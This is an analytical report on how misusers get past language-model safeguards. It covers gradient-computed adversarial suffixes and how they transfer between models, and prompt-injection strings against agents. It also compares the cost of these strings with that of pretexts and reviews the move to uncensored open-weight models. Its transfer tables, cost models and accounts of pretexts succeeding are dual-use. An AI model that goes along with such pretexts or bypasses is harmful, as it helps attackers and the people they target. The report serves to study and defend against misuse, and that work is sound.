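There are too many possible strings to try them all, so the program uses gradients to estimate how the loss would change if one piece of the string were different. It tests the most promising changes on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so the method needs an open-weight model.

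Zou and colleagues also looked for strings that would work on many requests and many models by adding up the losses over a set of forbidden requests and up to four open-weight models. A user can paste the resulting string after almost any request without computing anything further.

A determined person could get the computing time needed. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted the method to indirect prompt injection, which targets other people's AI agents, in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Computing a string for one task took about an hour and a half on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and computing one meant to work across 18 tasks took about 22 hours.

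### Why a string sometimes works on another model

Zou and colleagues computed their strings on two families of open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on the hosted models of the time with 388 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests each model tried to fulfil.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
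| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of two strings from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One string from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Several strings in turn, until one worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row is the most favourable to the attacker, because a request counted as a success if any of the strings worked. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to answer each time. Claude 2 almost never complied, so even in 2023 the method's success depended heavily on which model was attacked.

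Zou and colleagues suggest that the strings did well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so a string that exploits a pattern Vicuna learned from ChatGPT could work on both. But this can't be the whole explanation, because strings from open models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across the hosted models. Zou and colleagues also found that when the search ran too long, the string kept improving on the open models but got worse on other models, presumably because it had adapted to quirks that only the open models had.

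*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that a model's internal representations of computed strings are close to those of the text the strings are meant to produce. The model may therefore process the gibberish as though it were meaningful. If models trained on similar text develop similar representations, the same gibberish could affect several of them in much the same way. This last step is speculative, and the paper calls transfer between models an open problem.

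A later paper, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that strings computed on Llama 3.2, which has more safety training than Qwen, transferred to Qwen better than strings computed on Qwen transferred to Llama. This suggests that misusers would usually be working in the harder direction, developing strings on a weakly guarded open model and then using them against a well-guarded hosted one.

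Small changes to a model can also make a string useless. *Snare* (2026) tested strings on an open model and on a copy with some additional training, and found that almost none that worked on one worked on the other. That training was meant to defeat this kind of attack, so a provider's routine updates may disable fewer strings.

### Do the strings still work on hosted models?

Newer versions of the method still transfer well to old models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a string computed on Vicuna. It did better than earlier methods on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models, but its success rates there were still low.

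Hofer and colleagues tested more recent models. They computed strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tried the successful ones on seven other models. A string counted as successful if it made an AI agent carry out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email, while the agent was doing a job for its user.

| Model attacked | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
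| Qwen3-4B, where the strings came from | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on a model nearly sixty times as large from the same family, but lost almost all of it on models from other companies. Whether two models belong to the same family therefore seems to matter more than whether they are similar in size. A provider that publishes open-weight relatives of its hosted models might be more vulnerable to these strings than this table suggests, although Hofer and colleagues didn't test such a pair outside the Qwen family.

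The low rates may not be final for other reasons too. Hofer and colleagues used only one source model, and they acknowledge that computing a string on several at once, as Zou and colleagues did, could improve transfer. Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, because the agent has to take a precise action, not merely give a forbidden answer. All the targets date from 2025. Still, poor transfer is the best-supported technical explanation for why computed strings are rare, at least since hosted models moved on from GPT-3.5.

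Misusers left few traces of computed attack strings in late 2023, although the published success rates were high. Some of those rates may have been overstated. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran the suffix method on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. When they counted every reply without the usual refusal phrases as a success, a test they adapted from Zou and colleagues' work, the method succeeded 34% to 90% of the time. A stricter automated judge, more relevant to someone who needs working malware, also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. It put the success rate at 18% to 34%.

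### Filters, patches and skill

An unreadable string looks nothing like normal writing, so a provider could screen for it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a filter that scores how unusual each short run of words is compared with ordinary text. Its threshold lets through 99.9% of real text. On a service that receives a million messages a day, the filter would still block about 1,000 harmless ones, and probably more if the users are programmers, who often paste in error logs and random-looking keys.

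Attackers can also adapt by searching only for strings the filter accepts, and the same work compares such attacks with the original ones. A filter therefore makes the original attacks riskier but does not rule out the method. No provider described in the reports above has said that it uses such a filter.

Classifiers are probably a bigger obstacle than filters. The forbidden request remains readable in front of the string, so an input classifier can still detect it. If the string works on the model, an output classifier can still recognise the recipe in the reply. A string computed only to overcome an open model's refusal isn't designed to get past either classifier. The strongest computed attack that Zhu and colleagues tested worked because the program had queried the deployed safeguards directly, which requires no open-weight model.

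Patching is a weaker explanation for the rarity of these strings. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. WIRED reported in August 2023 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each introduced blocks against the attacks in the paper, but could not yet block such attacks in general. Blocking a particular string stops people who copy it from a paper or a forum, but anyone who can run the search program can compute a new one. Zou and colleagues obtained different strings by starting the search from different random points.

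The skill required probably deterred most misusers in 2023. They would have had to run research code on rented hardware and debug it, whereas they could just paste a template. Coding agents have since reduced the skill needed. The denial-of-service operator in the Talos logs seems to have understood little about programming and still got working attack software. An agent might refuse to build a jailbreaking tool, but in the logs, claiming to be doing security research often changed an agent's response.

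Lack of skill is an even weaker explanation for state groups. GTG-20006's agents kept rewriting malware until security products stopped detecting it, and computing a suffix takes the same kind of repeated search. The group evidently does such work when it needs to get past an obstacle.

### Would anyone notice?

The rival explanation is that misusers do compute attacks and nobody reports them. But Google's January 2025 report on Gemini, as quoted by TechTarget, found no "original or persistent attempts" by the hackers Google tracks to use prompt attacks or other threats specific to machine learning. This finding is old and covers only accounts that Google had linked to known attackers, but it is based on the requests themselves and not only on what people posted in public.

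A later search by Google could have missed every computed string. In 2026 Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. It first searched for popular phrases, which a computed string needn't contain, then had Gemini judge the matches, and finally had people review the results. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to improve a site's search ranking, and instructions telling AI agents to stay away. Google saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet put published research to use at scale, but it acknowledges that its search might miss uncommon patterns.

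Lists of known attacks include cases with no malicious attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine-learning systems, mostly from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. In some of them, academics had attacked a working product without malice. People who collect such cases are clearly keen to find them, so they would probably mention a criminal caught using a computed suffix.

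Under-reporting could therefore hide a few cases, most plausibly among skilled groups whose requests only the provider can see. It is a poor explanation for why attack strings are rare among ordinary misusers, because Creo and colleagues found no sign that such strings were common in two million conversations, and a suffix typed into a coding agent would be in the recovered logs.

### What each success costs

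The gap between research and practice is older than chatbot jailbreaks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that depend on machine learning, and that researchers should take attackers' costs into account. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions.

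Computed attack strings are rarely seen outside the laboratory partly because attackers usually have neither the detector's weights nor a way to query it. Someone attacking a hosted language model, however, can query it freely and download similar models to practise on. For these attackers, access therefore matters less than whether a computed string is worth the trouble when other methods are available.

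A test by Zou and colleagues hints at an answer. One of the researchers took the requests that had still failed on GPT-3.5 and spent at most 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each. The model then answered nearly all of them. The computed strings presumably remained attached, so the test doesn't show that rewording alone would have been enough.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two other simple approaches on open-weight models. Readable prompts that used persuasion succeeded 53% of the time under the stricter judge, compared with 27% for the suffix method, but they got five attempts at each request and the suffix method got one. The researchers also sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. By the stricter standard, Llama 2 gave a harmful answer at least once to half of the requests.

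Query-only tools also did better than strings computed on a surrogate. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time on GPT-5, compared with under 1% for the transferred strings. To keep the language model that writes TAP's attacks from refusing, the researchers told it, among other measures, that the work was a defensive security assessment in a sandbox. This was broadly true in their case, but attackers in the recovered logs made much the same claim.

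In another test, on Qwen3-4B, random guesses did at least as well as gradients, with 33% success compared with 25%. The random version still needed the open model to score each guess, but the result suggests that gradients add little in this setting.

The cost of each successful answer can be written as:

cost per success = *F*/*N* + (*c* + *bL*)/*p*

- *F* is the cost of setting up the attack, and *N* is the number of successes over which the misuser can spread it.
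- *c* is the cost of one try.
- *b* is the chance that a try gets the account banned, and *L* is what the misuser loses if that happens.
- *p* is the chance that a try succeeds.

Each try costs *c* plus an average of *bL* in lost accounts. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, a misuser needs 1/*p* tries on average, or five when *p* = 0.2.

The following values are illustrative, because providers don't publish ban rates for particular methods. A pretext has no set-up cost. Suppose each try costs the user $1 in time and usage, 1% of tries lead to a ban, a ban costs $20, and half the tries succeed. The cost per success is then ($1 + $0.20)/0.5, or $2.40.

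Suppose a computed string costs $500 to set up. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for the chip, one of Hofer and colleagues' 22-hour runs would cost about $66 and four about $263, and the rest would pay for a few hours of a skilled person's time. Software sends the requests, so each try costs $0.10. Because an unreadable string is easier to notice, suppose also that each try carries a 5% chance of a ban, which adds an expected $1 to its cost. If 20% of tries succeed and the misuser wants ten answers, each answer costs 500/10 + (0.10 + 1)/0.2, or $55.50. The pretext would remain cheaper until its success rate fell to about 2%.

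For someone who wants 1,000 answers, the set-up adds only $0.50 to each, which brings the cost down to $6.00 per answer. At that price, the computed string is cheaper than using pretexts if pretexts succeed less than 20% of the time.

| Computed string | Cost per success | Pretext success rate at which the two cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10 successes | $55.50 | about 2% |
| 1,000 successes | $6.00 | 20% |
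| 1,000 successes, but only 2% of tries work | $55.50 | about 2% |
| 1,000 successes, with replacement accounts at $4 | $2.00 | 52% |

The third row uses the upper end of what Hofer and colleagues found on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which eliminates the advantage of working at scale. Judging by the OALABS logs, most misusers' pretexts probably succeed much more than 2% of the time.

The last row uses the price that Trim paid a reseller for a key. Cheap accounts lower the cost of the computed string more than that of the pretext, because bans make up most of the string's cost per try. The pretext's cost falls only from $2.40 to $2.08, which leaves the string slightly cheaper than the pretext. This assumes that strings still work 20% of the time, which recent tests don't support for most hosted models. Cheap accounts also make it easier to run a query-only tool on the hosted model without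 a surrogate.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a safeguard that blocks pretexts will often block strings too. When Anthropic replayed its bounty testers' prompts against a model with two classifiers, about 0.5% got a creditable answer. At that success rate, a pretext would cost $240 per success and a string about $220, even if the string were reused for 1,000 successes. At either price, an attacker has good reason to try a different model.

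## When do misusers leave hosted models for uncensored ones they run themselves?

Some misusers, especially those who want sexual content, give up on hosted models altogether after repeated refusals. But most of the hackers in the available evidence keep using hosted models, probably because uncensored ones do worse work and refusals are seldom hard to get around. Many people who make sexual abuse images of children seem to use models on their own computers from the start.

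### What an uncensored model costs

Few users have to remove a model's refusals themselves. Someone else retrains an open-weight model on examples that contain no refusals, or edits its weights directly, and publishes the result on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Others then compress it to run on smaller machines. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published there between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a tool released in late 2025 automated the work, and about 338 a month after that. The copies usually stay available even if Hugging Face removes the original.

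The hardware a user needs depends partly on how much the model is compressed. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, but 4 gigabytes at half a byte, which fits on many laptops. A model with 235 billion parameters would need about 118 gigabytes after the same compression. Of the models that 10a Labs found, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so many of the models people can easily run at home are small by current standards.

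People without the hardware to run an uncensored model can still avoid the big providers' safeguards by renting access to one. 10a Labs describes a company that sells uncensored models through an API, alongside mainstream ones, for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an experiment in which a model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 10% to 47%, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing refusals can also change unrelated behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and uncensored versions of two models on 21,600 predictions about Polish share prices. Uncensoring made one model less confident and the other more confident. Neither showed any skill at the task.

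Uncensored models don't always comply. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that retrained models answered 78% of harmful test requests, up from 21% for the original models. Models with edited weights answered 68%, up from 13%.

### The hacker who switched

In the best-documented case of a refusal driving someone away, a Spanish-speaking hacker in the Cisco Talos study switched to an uncensored model after the first one refused to attack small apps inside Telegram. According to Cisco Talos, the uncensored model did the work quickly. Once the method was settled, the hacker let the agent go through a list of apps by itself and write a report on each.

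The agent found and exploited real flaws, some of them elementary, such as a leftover developer mode that let it skip the login. In at least one case it copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal. The hacker also rebuilt one victim's app under a new name, with an administrative console.

An uncensored model was therefore good enough for an operation that could steal money, at least against poorly built apps. But Talos doesn't name either model or say whether the uncensored one ran on the hacker's own machine or on a service like the one 10a Labs describes. It doesn't report a similar switch by any of the other nine users it profiles, though several of them were also refused.

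### What criminals say about running their own

Check Point Research found that in early 2026, forum users at every skill level were interested in running models themselves. They wanted to avoid moderation and account bans and to keep their work private. Some installed an uncensored model and gave it a long list of malware to write. More established criminals first asked what the hardware would cost and whether the answers would be reliable.

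People who replied estimated that a capable customised model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months to train, though a small ready-made one is free to download. They admitted that the models "hallucinate a lot" without heavy investment. A seller of hacking tools, who presumably knows what useful output looks like, called running models locally "more of a burden than something productive", but still found commercial models useful despite their growing restrictions.

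RAPTOR's developers, whose legitimate hacking framework criminals have shared, reached a similar conclusion in their own tests. Hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, for about three cents per flaw, while they marked local models as "often broken". Code that compiles may still not work. One of the hosted models was GPT-4, so the comparison is probably out of date for both hosted and local models.

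*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a review by the security company ReliaQuest, finds more enthusiasm for uncensored models. It describes forum users coming to prefer them because they are predictable, can run privately and don't depend on a provider keeping a session open. Users rank them in dedicated threads and accept that they are weaker. One Russian-speaking user complained that OpenAI's models had been unusable for a long time.

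Timing may explain part of the disagreement. ReliaQuest's page is undated, but it mentions Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released several months after the period Check Point Research covered. Some hosted models had become stricter by then. Neither company counts how many people hold each view.

ReliaQuest also found signs that people pay for less restricted hosted models. OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security professionals more freedom in hacking-related work, and a seller offered these accounts at prices rising from $140 to $600. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest couldn't verify the offers, but people would pay these prices only if they thought an approved account on a strong model was worth much more than an uncensored model they could download for free.

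In BI.ZONE's sample of underground posts about AI, 22% concern uncensored models, and nearly all the rest are about bypassing the restrictions on public models. The 22% probably understates how many people use uncensored models. Jailbreaks keep failing, so their users have to keep asking for new ones, whereas someone with a working local model has less reason to post.

Security companies also differ on which way the market is moving. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, which describes the end of 2025, reports that underground sellers still relied on commercial platforms while claiming to offer uncensored alternatives. Flashpoint reports that in the first half of 2026 individual criminals increasingly ran automated tools locally. But a tool that runs locally can still send its requests to a hosted model, as Claude Code does.

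### What the download counts include

ThreatDown, a security company, found 6,644 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 whose publishers labelled them "uncensored" or something similar. The models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Security Buzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* points out that download counts don't measure how many people were involved or what they did with the models. One user may download several versions, and automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly.

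Some of the most downloaded uncensored models were not modified to remove refusals. Lin, Li and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models, and the most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral 7B, a base model that its developer released without safety mechanisms. Ordinary developers build on base models, so many of these downloads will have had nothing to do with misuse.

The publishers' descriptions give more information about what the models are for. Lin, Li and colleagues found 3,446 models whose descriptions or tags mentioned sexual role-play and 413 that mentioned offensive cybersecurity. They also searched 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Most of the 32 promoted applications. In the others, experienced users taught people how to set up their own replacement for services like WormGPT.

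The two studies of software built on these models differ widely on how much of it is malicious. 10a Labs had an AI model classify 1,643 applications on GitHub in a single pass, with no human check, and it labeled 25% explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. Lin, Li and colleagues had an earlier set of 229 applications reviewed by two security professionals, who judged 14 (about 6%) malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. The later set may contain more hacking tools, but the gap is so large that the two teams probably also used different standards for what counts as malicious.

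10a Labs also found that new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began around the time models became easier to install, before the automated tool increased their supply. The difficulty of installation therefore seems to have limited use more than a shortage of uncensored models did.

### Why many hackers stay

Several of the attackers Anthropic describes used hosted models when they could have run their own. Affiliates of ShinyHunters had the skill to rent and run their own servers but used a stolen key to a hosted model, and GTG-50020 stole keys and tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. Most of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse had used its hosted coding agent.

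This evidence has a gap, because a provider sees only the people who keep using its models. An attacker who was refused twice and then downloaded a model would appear in Anthropic's records only as a user who stopped sending requests. The thefts are still informative, because these attackers took risks to get something that a free model evidently didn't give them.

A simple calculation shows why refusals alone may not drive people away. Suppose a hosted model complies with a share *p* of requests, and its work is usable a share *h* of the time when it does. An uncensored model complies with a share *u*, and its work is usable a share *w* of the time. If tries cost the same, the hosted model gives more usable results as long as

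*p* > (*u* × *w*)/*h*

Suppose the uncensored model answers 70% of requests (*u* = 0.7), roughly what Lin, Li and colleagues measured. The other values here are guesses for illustration. For a hacker who needs working exploits, suppose 80% of the hosted model's answers are usable and 20% of the uncensored model's. The hosted model is then the better choice unless it refuses more than about 82% of requests. For someone who wants erotic fiction, the difference in quality is smaller, perhaps 90% against 70%, and the hosted model is the better choice unless it refuses more than about 46% of requests.

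If uncensored models improved until half their exploits were usable, the hacker would have reason to leave the hosted model at a refusal rate of about 56%. The same safeguards would then drive many more people away. The calculation leaves out bans and privacy, which favour the uncensored model, and the cost of hardware, which favours the hosted one.

ReliaQuest argues that safeguards are worth having even when they only push criminals onto weaker models, because the criminals then do worse work. This seems right for hacking at present. But the provider can no longer watch and report them, because developers can't monitor what people ask a model that runs on the user's own computer (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026).

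### Which harms go with which choice

Leaving hosted models suits people who only need a modest model for their task. Sexual role-play is the clearest example, and much of it is legal. Lin, Li and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Simple attacks can also fit this pattern, as the Telegram hacker's did. Espionage can too, because spies may accept some loss of quality in exchange for secrecy. The Chinese group UNC6508 put open-weight models in its victims' cloud accounts, where no provider could monitor their use.

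**Using hosted and self-run models together** is more attractive for complex hacking, malware and fraud, because the hosted model can do the difficult but innocent parts, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Trim's scanning platform also paired a hosted model with an open-weight one. Commercial services mix models too. Of the 52 web applications, 71% also offered a closed model or an open-weight one that still had its refusals. One erotic role-play service ran renamed uncensored models for most users and gave subscribers on its more expensive plans access to stronger ones, including GPT-4.

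This pattern leaves the least evidence. The provider sees only ordinary programming requests, and nobody sees the rest unless the attacker leaves logs behind.

Misusers have reason to **start locally** when they want to make sexual abuse images of children, because mainstream hosted services firmly block such images and making them can lead to a police investigation. Europol (2026) reports that people who make these images with AI mostly advise one another to run models only on their own machines. The rules of one large dark-web board forbid requests for online generators. These models generate images, so this is indirect evidence about language models, but it is the best example of people avoiding hosted services from the start instead of leaving after a refusal.

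The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) why local use is practical. Offenders share small add-ons that adapt an image model, run on ordinary computers and need no internet connection. The foundation found 202 customised models on a single forum in December 2025. It assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that year but doesn't report how many came from local models. It criticises companies for releasing tools without adequate safeguards. It also found abusive images on public chatbot websites, so offenders evidently use online services too when the safeguards are weak.

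Terrorists may also switch to uncensored models, but there is little evidence of this. Michigan Public cites a Counter Extremism Project report that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Nobody has shown that the claim was true or that the AI's answer was useful.

In the cases Anthropic describes, people doing biological and missile work didn't switch to models they ran themselves, even though Anthropic's safeguards repeatedly blocked some of that work. The scientists turned to weaker Claude models or to other companies' more permissive ones, and the rocket developers kept returning to Claude. Both groups needed expert help, and the small models that are easiest to run at home are probably the worst at providing it.

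## How far can this evidence be trusted?

Everything known about misusers' methods comes from people who posted something, sold something, got caught, left files exposed or entered a contest. Criminologists call the crime that never reaches official statistics the "dark figure". *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that misbehave, applies the term to incidents that developers don't publish, and calls the gap a structural feature of the record. Misuse by users has the same gap. Nobody knows how large it is, but it is often possible to work out which way it biases the evidence.

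### Who is missing

Researchers who study forums see only what people are willing to share, which overrepresents templates relative to pretexts. Some people will also keep a good computed attack to themselves. But a string that worked on any request would be as easy to paste as a template, and hobbyists like to share what they find, so the lack of such strings on forums is some evidence that few are circulating. It is hardly any evidence about strings that an attacker computes for one request and uses once.

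Researchers who study markets are also likely to miss people who compute attacks for their own use, because those people have nothing to advertise. Public collections of incidents have gaps too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards visible or newsworthy cases because it relies heavily on the media and public submissions. It is unlikely to include, for example, a fraudster who persuaded a chatbot to improve a letter.

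Providers see far more, but only among the accounts they catch. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, and the researchers then kept those with enough detail to classify. Someone who spread the work over several accounts, or asked for one thing and left, could easily be missed at either stage. Pretexts are probably the most undercounted, since a good one looks like an honest request. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the behaviour that the analysis linked to the highest risk, which is sensible but means that the next sample will contain more of what Anthropic already knew to look for.

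Anthropic chose its case studies partly for their novelty, which should favour cases with unusual jailbreaks. Finding ordinary methods in them is therefore slightly stronger evidence that such methods are typical. But Anthropic may have judged novelty by what the attackers did to their victims, not by how they got Claude to help.

Recovered logs come from people who slipped up. Cisco Talos says it has its collection because "actors make mistakes". Careless attackers probably prefer easy methods, but skilled attackers can be careless too, as the operators of Hephaestus were when they left files behind.

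The logs may also over-represent people whose methods worked. If Claude and Codex had consistently refused the attacker in the OALABS logs, he might never have reached the server that led to his discovery, and nobody would have read his sessions. Pretexts therefore probably fail more often overall than they did for him.

Contests bias the evidence the other way, towards methods that take a lot of work. They also miss some skilled testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe the mostly critical reaction on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, to OpenAI's bounty for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and one user who did this kind of work thought that was a lot to ask.

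The attacks contestants choose to try also affect the scores Gray Swan publishes for how well new models resist requests about chemical and biological weapons. To the extent that those scores are based on contest attacks, they measure resistance to the kinds of attacks contestants like to write.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 people misuse hosted models, and that their chance of appearing in a published report depends on their method.

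| Method | Misusers | Chance that a provider catches the user and publishes the method | Expected cases in reports | Share of reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | 600 | 2% | 12 | 44% |
| Template | 300 | 5% | 15 | 55% |
| Computed attack | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2% |

Templates now look more common than pretexts, although half as many people use them. Computed attacks make up 10% of misuse but only about 2% of reported cases, an average of half a case. The chance that the reports contain no computed attack is 0.995^100, or about 61%.

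If we knew the rates, we could undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate, so that 12 cases at 2% would become 600 people again. No provider has published such rates. Each rate combines the chance that the provider notices the user with the chance that it then publishes the method. If providers noticed computed attacks and pretexts equally often, but published the method only a quarter as often for computed attacks, that difference alone could produce the 2% and 0.5% in the table.

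The bias could also run in the other direction, because an unreadable string is easier to notice than a plausible lie. If providers caught and published 5% of computed attacks, the reports would contain five on average out of 32 cases, or 16%, which overstates their share. The chance of the reports containing none would fall to about 0.6%, so the absence of computed attacks would be strong evidence that few people used them. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on whether providers' reluctance to publish computed attacks outweighs how easy the attacks are to spot.

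### Why providers and security companies hold things back

The best reason for withholding a method is that other people would copy it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says on its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page that publications on AI and cyber threats can create "information hazards", and that experts review all the material before publication.

This reason is much weaker once a provider has fixed the flaw. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms from Anthropic's bounty that forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these agreements do more to protect the companies' reputations than the public. They point out that companies grade the reported jailbreaks themselves and have an incentive to understate their severity.

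Fear of lawsuits may matter too. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of its models' risks could help someone prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave accept that an understaffed or disorganised safety team could also explain such silence. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers. The founder of the AI Incident Database argues that companies need to integrate their legal and engineering departments better for the industry to get useable safety data.

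None of these motives fully explains why no provider has reported a computed attack by a misuser. A provider can report that somebody used an attack string without publishing the string. Google's May 2026 report, for example, classified its cases by kind of method. Concern for reputation could even favour disclosure, because it is less embarrassing to be beaten by an expert with a rented chip than by someone who said the request was for homework. But a provider might keep quiet to avoid encouraging other people to try such attacks, particularly if it had no general fix.

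Companies also have reasons to publicise misuse. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study based partly on interviews with practitioners of open-source intelligence (investigation using public information), recommends treating AI companies as interested parties even when their disclosures are technically accurate. One practitioner suggested that dramatic accounts of AI behaviour may serve commercial purposes and investor relations. Announcing that it has caught state hackers makes a provider's model look powerful and its investigators look good. This incentive may lead providers to exaggerate how formidable the attackers were, but it gives them little reason to misreport which jailbreak method the attackers used.

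The same is probably true of security companies. Cisco Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection, and advises organisations to start exploring AI agents for their own defence now. Cisco sells security products, so alarming findings suit it. But it could profit from reporting either that anyone can get past safeguards with a simple lie or that criminals have automated their jailbreaks. Its commercial interest is therefore a better reason to distrust words like "exploding", which Talos uses for attackers' use of AI, than to distrust its account of the methods.

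Outsiders can check little of this evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on their general disclosure, asked 23 companies for transparency reports and received seven, down from 14 the year before. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reporting of outside audits is inconsistent both across and within developers. Companies can also miss incidents when they search their own records. Anthropic's first scan for cases of its models misbehaving missed one of four, according to *Deviant Machines*.

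### What can finding no cases prove?

If a share *p* of misusers use computed attacks, the chance of finding no such attacks among *n* randomly chosen misusers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper limit on the true share when a sample contains none.

For 832 accounts the limit is 3/832, or about 0.36%. This would apply if Guru and colleagues had picked the accounts at random, checked each one's method and found no computed attacks. They didn't pick the accounts at random or check each one's method, so their data contain no information about computed attacks.

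Even a proper study would need some caution about the limit:

- If the reviewers recognised only half of the computed attacks they saw, the limit would double to 0.72%.
- If the 832 accounts belonged to only 200 people, it would be about 1.5%.
- The limit would apply only to the group from which the researchers drew the sample, such as banned accounts, and not to misusers whom Anthropic never noticed.

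A small share can still be a serious problem. In a population of 10,000 misusers, 0.36% is 36 people, which would matter a great deal if most of them worked for intelligence agencies.

The evidence that does record methods comes from far fewer people. Google and Anthropic give some indication of the method in ten of the twelve named cases compared earlier, and none of the ten involved a computed attack. If those ten were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share of computed attacks as high as 26%. Adding the eight people or groups in the Talos study whose approach is known lowers that limit to about 15%. The OALABS logs contain more than 1,000 sessions, but all from one attacker, so they add only one person to the count.

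Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos models in its cyber cases, but this finding has the same weakness. Without knowing how many attackers tried those models, we can't use it to set an upper limit on how often they succeed.

### Where the sources agree, and what none of them covers

Forum researchers, providers and log investigators have all found misusers relying on simple methods, but each group could be wrong for a different reason. Forum users may hide their most sophisticated methods, providers may not disclose the ones they see, and the people who leave logs may be too careless to use such methods. Still, computed attacks are unlikely to be common among ordinary misusers, because all three explanations would have to hold at once and competing companies would have to have kept equally quiet about the attacks.

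Agreement between sources is most persuasive when it goes against a source's bias. Contests favour elaborate attacks, yet a simple method, rewording a question to resemble ordinary science, was one of the two most successful strategies in Anthropic's bounty for its first classifiers. Gray Swan's contests are weaker support, because most of the methods that worked there took more knowledge than making up a pretext does.

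Some of the apparent agreement between sources comes from shared data. Anthropic supplied 11 months of the account data behind Guru and colleagues' study to Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches, so treating the two as separate evidence counts many of the same accounts twice. Providers also exchange tips. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, member companies signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 that covers jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. If two providers describe the same method, one may have learned to look for it from the other.

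Careful, skilled people whose methods work are missing from all these sources. They have no reason to post their methods or enter a contest, they delete their logs, and they may never do anything that leads to a ban. The evidence that people use simple methods is therefore much stronger for ordinary criminals than for state groups, which appear in the providers' reports only when they get caught.

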